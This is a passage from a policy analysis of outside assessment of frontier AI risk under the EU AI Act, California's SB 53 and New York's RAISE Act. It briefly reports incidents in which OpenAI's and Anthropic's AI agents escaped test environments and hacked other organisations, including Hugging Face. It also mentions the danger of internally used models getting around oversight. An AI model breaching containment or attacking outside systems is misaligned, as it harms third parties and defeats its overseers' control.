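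The rule on past contracts goes further than the Code's definition of independence, which covers only ties to the signatory whose model is being tested. If OpenAI hired a biologist to test a model in March, the Commission would have to weigh that contract before appointing her to evaluate an Anthropic model in September. This makes it harder for people who depend on the industry for work to evaluate its models. But few people have experience testing frontier models, and many of them probably got it by working for developers. A strict reading of the rule would leave the Commission with few candidates.

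The company can submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert fails the legal criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment on this basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel's 60 experts advise the AI Office and national authorities. According to the European Commission, most work in academia, and they serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. No country has more than three nationals on the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. Three members, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, led or helped to lead working groups that drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

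The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority and must include a justification and the relevant facts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can respond by requesting information, evaluating the model or requesting measures from the company. A third of the members, or 20 people on a full panel, can also ask the Commission to send a company an information request. They must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office may refuse.

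The panel therefore can't order a company to give access to a model or revise an estimate. It can record a concern in a form that the AI Office would find awkward to ignore, and its members may later carry out the evaluation if the Commission appoints them.

### Can these experts question a risk estimate?

Signatories give the AI Office their risk estimates and justifications in a Model Report. The AI Office can ask non-signatories for similar information under Article 91. Since Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks, a badly reasoned estimate may be a compliance problem and may also be a reason to investigate the risk itself.

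An appointed expert could therefore ask why the developer in the biological example expects 20 attackers a year and not 200. Testing the model would not show whether that estimate is too low. With 200 attackers and the same safeguards, 20 would get past them, and the added probability of a successful attack would rise from about 1 in 560 to about 1 in 56.

Article 92 seems to cover more than tests of the model, although its reference to evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model" could be read that narrowly. The stated purposes of these evaluations are to assess compliance and investigate systemic risks, and neither is possible from test results alone. The implementing regulation also expects experts to receive sensitive information as part of their appointment. But the Commission decides what to ask the experts and could limit them to running tests.

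No other outsider in the EU system has the same position. The company chooses the evaluators, researchers and board assurance providers, and it does not have to show the evaluators or researchers its risk estimate.

Even so, the Commission would find it hard to penalize a company over a disputed estimate. The Code sets no maximum risk, so showing that the probability is 1 in 56 would not by itself prove a breach. The Commission would probably have to show that the company used poor methods or ignored evidence. Before imposing a fine, it must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can hire outside technical experts, who may examine the Commission's file under confidentiality terms. A serious dispute could end with experts chosen by each side arguing over the same estimate.

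### What has happened since enforcement began

In the year before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office discussed with companies how to improve their risk assessments, in what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". The first formal requests for information went to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

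Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 14 October that the requests dealt with security, "external evaluation" and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The replies should help the AI Office compare how companies choose and use outside evaluators.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about incidents in the summer in which their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

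The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether each one affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments as a result. This is the clearest case so far of outsiders whom the companies did not choose asking about a developer's reasoning on risk. The panel asked its questions in writing and did not examine a model.

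The EU could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, though they may be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This suggests that the Commission had not yet demanded access to either company's models over the incidents.

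Opening an investigation would not by itself bring in an outside evaluator. Formal proceedings prepare for a possible fine, and the Commission can evaluate a model with or without them. The replies matter more because, if the AI Office finds them insufficient, it will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation. The voluntary documents could not meet that condition because the AI Office had not gathered them under Article 91.

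### Staff, timing and discretion

Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported that the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Those 40 people have to evaluate models, read Model Reports and follow up on incidents. Appointed experts can help, but staff still have to select them, define their work and judge the results. The AI Office can probably examine a few estimates closely, but not every estimate for every new model.

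The AI Office also tends to act late. It normally receives the Model Report only when a model goes on the market, and the steps that follow take time. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and the AI Office sent its request in October and was still assessing the reply in December. People may have been using a model for months before an expert questions an estimate.

The Commission has some power to act sooner. Companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and in urgent cases it can order interim measures that keep a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement, and it is unlikely to have much evidence about a model whose risk assessment it hasn't seen.

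The incidents have also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of that exemption. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might be unable to send experts to examine a model during testing. A separate problem is that companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

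The Commission has a choice at each stage. Under Article 92, it "may" evaluate a model and "may" appoint experts, and a qualified alert doesn't oblige it to do either. Neither the article nor the implementing regulation requires it to publish what an evaluation finds. The possibility of an evaluation gives companies some reason to make their estimates defensible, but the public can't assume that anyone has checked a particular estimate.

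The AI Office also plans an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period, according to the European Commission. These evaluators could see how a company arrives at its estimate while the work is still under way. The AI Office has asked for views on what they should be free to publish, on what grounds a company could redact their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them.

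## California's SB 53: a duty to describe outside assessment

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to tell the public how they use outside assessors but, on the usual reading, does not require them to use any. This requirement is much weaker than the EU Code's default duty of outside testing. But SB 53 applies to every company within its scope, not only to those that volunteer, and the state can enforce any promises a company makes about outside assessors in its framework.

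### The two clauses

The California Legislature mentioned outside assessors in two places in SB 53. Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. The fifth is using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and how well the developer's mitigations work.

Section 22757.12(c) requires the developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

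The statute sets no minimum content for the summary. In the biological example, the developer might report that outside biologists had repeated its uplift study and describe what they found, or it might write one sentence saying that two external experts had commented on the design of its tests. The statute encourages developers to match industry best practice in these disclosures but does not require it.

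The two clauses also use different terms, "third parties" in the framework clause and "third-party evaluators" in the report clause. A risk reviewer who read the developer's reasoning but never used the model is a third party but may not be an evaluator. A company could argue that its report need not mention the review, and it would be most tempted to do so if the reviewer had disagreed with it.

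### Does SB 53 require any outside assessment?

Legislative staff read the clauses as disclosure rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes a bill under which developers explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Its summary of the framework has developers disclose "whether third parties are involved". New York's amended RAISE Act has a very similar clause. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also treats that clause as a transparency requirement rather than a mandate for third-party assessment.

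The act arguably requires developers to use third parties, not just to describe their approach. Under the framework clause, a developer must describe how it approaches using third parties, which seems to imply that it uses some. A July 2025 version of the bill called for "the extent to which, and how" the developer would use them, but the final clause omits the words about extent. The developer must also "implement" its framework, and it is hard to implement an approach to using third parties without ever using one. Courts must also construe the act liberally to serve its purposes.

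This reading probably fails. A company's approach to outside assessment could be to use it rarely, or only when its own staff lack the expertise. The report clause refers to the "extent" of outside assessment, which can be zero. A court would have to serve the law's purpose, which is, according to the legislature's findings, "to create more transparency". Failing to use an outside assessor is also not among the four kinds of violation listed in the penalty section, which are failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework.

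The bill's history supports the same reading. The legislature considered an explicit audit requirement and deleted it, so a court would hesitate to find a mandate in vague words. This inference is a little weaker than it looks, because the deleted requirement concerned a developer's compliance with its own promises, while the framework clause concerns assessment of the risk.

A developer whose framework omitted third parties could face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", because the framework must cover all ten subjects. An honest statement that the developer relies on its own staff would probably meet the requirement.

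### How a description becomes binding

Suppose the developer in the biological example writes in its framework that, before each release, biologists from an independent organisation will run an uplift study on a version of the model without safeguards. SB 53 does not require the developer to make that promise, but section 22757.12(a) requires it to comply with its framework. If it releases a model without the study, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under section 22757.15.

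The company also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework or about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. For example, an announcement that outside biologists had tested the model for dangerous abilities might be misleading, even if literally true, if they had spent two days with the ordinary version and got mostly refusals. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

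The obvious weakness is that the company writes its own promise, and one like "We will consult external experts where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer that sentence to the one about biologists, because every specific commitment creates another possible violation. SB 53 could therefore make some frameworks vaguer about outsiders than they were as voluntary documents.

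The company can also change the promise. It has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new framework and a justification, and the statute does not require advance notice. A company whose outside biologists had not finished their assessment might amend its framework, release the model, and publish the amendment two weeks later. The attorney general could respond that a company must comply with its published framework until it publishes another. That seems the better reading of a transparency law, but the text does not settle the question. Even on that reading, the company would only have to publish the change before the release.

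The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the statute does not specify how to count violations. Skipping one promised study might count as a single violation, or as one for each model released without it. Bad publicity may well deter companies more than the fine.

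Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that argued against SB 53 as a federal standard, expected this to come from media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Outside assessors would often be the first to know that a company had cut a promised test short or described it too generously. Yet the act's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the September analysis, amendments had removed contractors, leaving red-teamers and auditors unprotected. The July version of the bill also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessment firms from reporting violations to the attorney general, but the final act has no such rule for outside firms.

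### What the statute leaves open

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not "third party". The term ordinarily means anyone other than the developer, so a consultant the developer pays and supervises probably qualifies. Bommasani and colleagues would call that consultant a second party. It is less clear whether a company under the same ownership as the developer qualifies. The statute defines "affiliate" to add up revenue but does not bar affiliates from acting as third parties.

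SB 53 sets no test of independence or expertise for outside assessors and no rule for selecting them, so the developer chooses. It gives assessors no right of access to the model, the company's documents or its staff, and guarantees them no time for their work. It has no equivalent of the EU Code's provisions on access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and on 20 business days for assessment.

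A developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

An earlier version of the bill would have made some of these gaps public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier staff analysis for a 16 July hearing, describes that version's much fuller disclosure duties.

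| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties in the framework | Extent to which, and how, the developer will use them | How the developer approaches using them |
| Third parties in the transparency report | Their access before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | Summary of the extent to which evaluators were involved |
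| Reasoning in the transparency report | Why the evidence leads to the stated results, and why the developer chose to deploy | No express requirement |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Audit of compliance | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The requirement to explain the reasoning would have done the most to expose risk estimates to outside review. The developer in the biological example would have had to explain publicly why its uplift study supported its conclusion about risk. Any biologist could then have objected that the developer had counted too few attackers, without a contract or access to the model. Under the final law, a summary of the assessment and its result may be too short to show where the reasoning went wrong.

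SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. One danger is that such a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer doesn't have to involve outsiders in the assessment or say in the summary whether it did.

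The office must keep these summaries secure and limit access to staff who need to see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The statute requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents but sets no similar duty for the summaries. A developer could therefore send the state a badly reasoned assessment that no outsider had seen, and no official would have to question it. The developer could promise in its framework to have outsiders review internal use, and that promise would bind it like any other.

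### The audit that California dropped

Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 had no audit clause when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act with one, and committee staff considered this arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add an audit requirement.

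From 2030, a large developer would have had to have an independent third party audit its safety and security protocol, as the bill then called the framework, every year. The developer would have had to give the auditor all the information needed to judge whether it had complied with the protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices. It would have kept the full report and sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days. The public would have seen only anonymised, aggregated information in the attorney general's annual report. Auditors who broke the rules would have faced civil penalties.

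This work called for a compliance auditor rather than a risk reviewer. The test of clarity was the more original part, because companies that write their own promises can make them too vague to check. If a promise applied only "where appropriate", the auditor could have reported that nobody could tell whether the company had complied.

Staff based much of their case on the California Report and added some arguments of their own. They compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. They also acknowledged that commenters on the report's draft had complained of few established evaluators, no agreed standards and poor access to models. They answered that government should help a useful market grow when economic forces alone won't support it. A 2030 start would give auditors about four years to prepare.

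The clause was still in the bill in late August, when Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) listed it among the bill's sections. The 5 September version omitted it. Committee staff attributed this and twelve other changes to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

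After these changes, the bill's main business critics, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, still opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. They objected to the quarterly summaries and to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations.

### Was it right to drop the audit?

Those who preferred the narrower bill could point out that people knew little about how to assess AI developers. A year later, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still called such assessment an open technical and policy challenge, since evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. A mandate written in 2025 to take effect in 2030 would have relied on guesses about both the models and the auditors, and the legislature could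 add one later. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised it for putting "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

That the science is immature is a better reason to be cautious about testing models than about auditing compliance. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the study it had promised by asking for the contract, the dates and the results, even without a reliable measure of biological risk.

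Postponing the audit also had a downside, because removing the clause took away a reason for firms to start training AI auditors before 2030. The argument interface makes about outside testing in the EU therefore applies here too. Disclosure gives people claims to check, but "trust but verify" also requires someone with access to the company's records to check them.

ARI's November 2025 paper criticized more than the missing audit. It pointed out that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. ARI wrote that SB 53 would not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a system already in use. ARI is right that the law sets no minimum, but a company that promised mitigation in its framework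 would have to carry it out.

These criticisms also show the limits of an audit alone, since an auditor checking a nearly empty framework would find the developer fully compliant. ARI therefore asked for minimum standards as well as verification.

ARI called SB 53 a good first step for transparency but argued against copying it into federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revisit the subject, while Congress might take years to fill the same gaps. ARI's argument is therefore compatible with a state starting with disclosure and adding verification later. California took a step in that direction in September 2026, when it created a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry for AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

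### Putting the law into practice

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, examines how California should implement SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues want stronger assessment of models, a robust system for verifying companies' claims, and enough information for the government about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious incidents, and another has joined Anthropic.

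They expect several early choices to shape California's approach for years, including how detailed frameworks should be. For outside assessment, the level of detail may matter as much as the number of qualified assessors. The attorney general can tell whether a company kept a promise to have outside biologists run a particular study, but not whether it consulted experts "where appropriate".

SB 53 does not clearly give any agency the power to demand that detail. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules about which federal incident-reporting standards are equivalent to California's, but not about the contents of frameworks. The attorney general could treat a very vague framework as a failure to publish a compliant document. A court would then have to decide how much detail a description needs to satisfy the law.

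Under SB 53, the government bodies that are supposed to verify companies' claims receive some evidence, including incident reports, internal-use summaries and disclosures from employees. But the act does not let them order access to a model and send in experts, as the European Commission can. An attorney general who suspected that a company had skipped its promised study would have to obtain the evidence through an investigation or a lawsuit.

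A new bill, AB 1, would change this. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that added the audit in 2025, introduced the bill on 7 December 2026 and describes it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release, and would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. Bauer-Kahan believes the public can't rely on companies' willingness to share information. She says it is unclear whether the past year's incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, met SB 53's reporting threshold.

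### Models below the compute threshold

SB 53's duties on outside assessment apply only to *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Many of the most capable models may fall below that line. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that.

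SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for those models, so Anthropic need not disclose whether outsiders took part in testing them. Its framework does not have to cover them either, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies only to risk from frontier models. Anthropic is presumably still a large frontier developer, since "most" suggests that at least one of its models crossed the threshold, but that status does not bring its smaller models under these rules.

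A company could promise in its framework to have all its models tested by outsiders. California probably could not enforce that promise for a model below the threshold, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and defines those risks as arising from frontier models.

Training compute used to be a reasonable guide to what a model could do. When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, 90% to 99% of it went to pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. More pre-training compute consistently produced stronger models. Developers now also rely heavily on later training in reasoning, on synthetic data, and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

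SB 53 accounts for some of this by including the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. If the developer then uses that model's outputs to train a new, smaller model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, only the smaller model's own training appears to count under the statute. The smaller model would be well under the threshold, though it might be almost as useful as the larger one to someone planning a biological attack.

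The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the same small model would exceed it. A signatory of the Code would need external evaluators for that model unless an exemption applied.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models SB 53 covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, and the statute does not require developers to publish the real figures. If a company releases a model without a transparency report, it may have broken the law, or it may have used less compute than people assumed.

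The legislature expected the definitions to need updating. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. The department can only advise, whereas the July 2025 bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. AB 1 would define large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. That could bring more companies under the strictest rules, but it would not by itself extend the law to models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

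## New York's RAISE Act and its dropped audit clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has lost most of what once set it apart, including a yearly independent audit that lawmakers deleted before the bill passed. The version Governor Hochul first signed would probably have covered the small distilled model that SB 53 does not cover, if the model's training compute cost more than $5 million, but the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 would not.

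### Which version had the audit?

The bill went through three printed versions in 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the first, S 6953, on 27 March. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the Assembly version to 5 March. An amended print, 6953-A, followed on 3 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 6953*. Print 6953-B replaced it on 9 June, and both houses passed that text on 12 June, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953*.

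Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. In this arrangement, known in New York as a chapter amendment, the governor signs the original bill and lawmakers then pass a second one with the agreed changes. No law requires them to do so, but no legislature has yet broken such an agreement, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Hochul signed the second bill, S 8828, on 27 March 2026.

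Sources disagree about whether the act the governor signed in December 2025 required an independent audit. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original act required one every year and that the 2026 amendment removed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists the audit among the signed act's requirements. But MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in June 2025 that lawmakers had removed the audit before the final vote.

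MultiState is right that the audit clause was dropped before the bill passed. The clause was section 1421(4) of the introduced bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). In print B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as passed, section 1421(4) covers reporting safety incidents, and no other provision requires an independent audit. S 8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shows that print B is the signed text, because it repeals the RAISE Act's provisions "as proposed in" that print and its Assembly twin.

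Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine may have worked from print A. Cooley's account of the original act combines employee protections from the introduced bill with maximum penalties from print B. Davis Wright Tremaine says the audit report goes to the state's homeland security division, a division the introduced bill does not mention. An excerpt on the New York State Senate's bill page defines "compute cost" in words that match neither the introduced bill nor print B, so it may come from print A.

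When the bill passed, eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* also wrongly listed third-party audits among its requirements. The California committee staff who compared the act with SB 53 in July 2025 likewise assumed that the act required an audit. New York had already dropped its audit requirement when Senator Wiener agreed to add a similar one to SB 53.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
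|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Test records that third parties could replicate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclosure of how the developer uses third parties | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5%, then 15% of compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

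### What the audit would have involved

The bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The duty would have begun when the act took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer. California's deleted clause would have given companies until 2030. The New York bill called for an "independent" audit "consistent with best practices" but defined neither term, and it did not forbid the auditor from having other financial ties to the developer.

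The dropped clause would have given the auditor access to unredacted material as necessary. It would have required a report, signed by the lead auditor, that assessed in detail the developer's steps to comply, identified any breaches and recommended improvements. The report also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to ensure it.

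The developer would have published the report with redactions and sent the redacted copy to the attorney general, who could have asked for the full text. The clause was more open than California's, under which the public would have seen only aggregated information from the attorney general.

The auditor would have checked compliance with all of section 1421, including its requirement for "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and its ban on deploying a model that would create such a risk. Critical harm included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people through a biological weapon, so the attack in the biological example, with 1,000 deaths, would qualify. An auditor checking compliance with those rules could hardly have avoided reviewing risk as well, including whether a 1 in 560 chance of an attack each year was reasonable and whether the 90% figure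 for the safeguards was sound.

It is uncertain how thoroughly auditors would have assessed developers' compliance. The bill set no numerical threshold for an unreasonable risk, and it called for an assessment of the developer's "steps to comply". A cautious auditor could have confirmed only that the developer had tested its safeguards and that a senior manager had approved the results. Many auditors would probably have done no more than this, because the developer would have been paying them and they had no agreed standard to apply.

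Besides the audit requirement, lawmakers removed two other provisions that supported outside scrutiny. The introduced bill required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Print B required only that the protocol enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act. Lawmakers also dropped the introduced bill's protection against retaliation for people who reported serious risks, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing those risks. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, said that state labor law already covered most of the conduct in question, MultiState reported.

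Print B still required developers to record tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. In the biological example, another team could have repeated the uplift study from those records only if the developer chose to share them, because print B gave third parties no right to see them. The 2026 amendment removed this recording requirement.

### The current wording and California's

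The amended act mentions outside assessors in the same two places as SB 53, the clauses on the framework and the transparency report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework and report duties identical. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, finds the same language in the two laws' framework clauses.

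The one small difference is that California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the ten listed subjects, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

New York's wording still doesn't require anyone to use an outside assessor, but it makes a vague framework harder to defend. A company that writes only "We will consult external experts where appropriate" has arguably described an approach, but it hasn't described in detail how it handles outside assessment, so New York's attorney general could seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. A company that uses one framework for both states may have to write it to New York's standard, and any specific promise it makes about outside assessment then binds it in both.

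The attorney general would still have to learn of a broken promise. The amended act has no whistleblower protections specific to frontier AI, whereas California protects at least some employees. Attorney General Letitia James's office does run a whistleblower portal for technology workers, which it publicised in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

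### A regulator that developers pay for

New York's largest addition to the Californian model is a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), receives incident reports and the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. From 2028 it must also produce an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act.

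Large frontier developers must register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They also pay the office's running costs in "pro rata shares", though the act does not specify whether the shares are based on revenue or some other measure. If a developer does not pay, the office can fine it an amount equal to what it owes, which makes it harder for any one company to put pressure on the office by withholding money.

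The "assessments" in the RAISE Act are fees that developers pay. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* describes the office as responsible for "assessing large frontier AI developers", which could be misread to mean that officials will examine models or risk estimates. The act gives the office no express right to test a model, enter a company or appoint experts, so its powers are much weaker than the European Commission's.

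DIGIT is also new. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, joined in September 2026 from an AI security company where he had been head of compliance. Registration opened on 10 November, and a week later James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit was still hiring.

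### Could the office bring back the audit?

Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act, and says it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" for information that would facilitate safety and transparency. These could, for example, cover the aftermath of incidents or have developers send their frameworks to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this broad authority with SB 53, which gives the Californian agency no comparable power.

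The best argument that the office could require audits by regulation is that an audit report counts as information. On this reading, the list of examples is not exhaustive and an independent report on compliance would serve transparency, so the office could require developers to publish one every year.

This argument would probably fail. Requiring a developer to publish a report that does not exist would amount to requiring it to commission one, and nothing in the act requires a developer to hire an outsider. The office may implement the act's provisions, but this would add one that the legislature considered and deleted. The penalty section also sets no penalty for failing to hire an auditor, although the attorney general could argue that the audit report was itself a required document.

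Gounardes evidently thought an audit needed legislation. In May 2026 he introduced a bill, S 10373, to require yearly third-party verification. According to his memo, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, "no mechanism exists to verify" that companies follow their safety plans. This is modest evidence about the office's powers, because a legislator might want to require something the office could already choose to do.

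The office has a better chance of setting terms for disclosures about evaluators. It could specify what "in detail" means for the clause on third parties, for example by requiring a framework to state how the developer selects them and what access they get. Under its reporting power, it could probably require each transparency report to name the evaluators and disclose how many days they worked, who paid them, and what they could not publish. California's legislature removed several disclosures of this kind from SB 53. New York's findings would support a disclosure rule, since they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

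It could also define "third-party evaluator" to exclude anyone with a financial stake in the developer. A company could still hire someone with such a stake, but it would have to report that no third-party evaluator took part. This might change companies' behaviour without requiring an assessment. A rule requiring companies to give evaluators a model version with few safeguards, or 20 business days for testing, would be harder to justify because it would regulate the assessment itself.

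Even under the strongest disclosure rule, the developer would still make the risk estimate. The office might learn that two biologists had spent four days on the model in the biological example without seeing the evidence for the 90% figure. It would have good reason to doubt the estimate of 1 in 560, but no clear power to send someone in to check it.

### Why New York followed California

In June 2025, MultiState reported concerns about the audit's cost and effectiveness. The audit clause was removed while California's SB 53 was still a bill, so alignment with California cannot explain its removal, though it does explain the later loss of the deployment ban, the safeguards duty and the replicable test records.

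Hochul gave two reasons for the later changes. In her signing memo, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. She also wanted a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act, according to Government Technology. The objection about specificity has some force against a ban on "unreasonable" risk that includes no way to measure it, but less against the fairly precise duty to keep test records.

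Matching California's law saves companies work because they can use largely the same framework and transparency report in New York and California. Uniformity is a weaker reason to drop the audit requirement, because one auditor could check compliance with both laws in a single visit. Illinois has also since adopted an audit requirement, so matching California no longer gives companies a single national standard.

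Alignment has not ended the federal objections. President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the act. In September 2026 a White House official was still complaining of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", Spangler reported.

Gounardes, who also sponsored the amendment that aligned the two laws, objects that the result leaves a "significant gap". He argues in his memo that the attorney general may lack the resources to investigate every company, and that companies will cut corners if they believe their rivals are. The attorney general's new unit may ease the first problem, but it does little about the second unless companies expect it to inspect their rivals.

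His bill would have a verifier check whether a developer complies with its framework, review its redactions, and check whether its public statements about catastrophic risk conflict with the verifier's findings. Developers would choose their verifiers, but neither side could have a financial stake in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. From 2029, only verifiers accredited by DIGIT could do the work. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary.

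This would still be mainly a compliance audit. A verifier could report that the safeguards had stopped only half of the attackers in the developer's own tests, contradicting a public claim of 90%, but would have no clear mandate to report an opinion that 20 attackers a year was too low.

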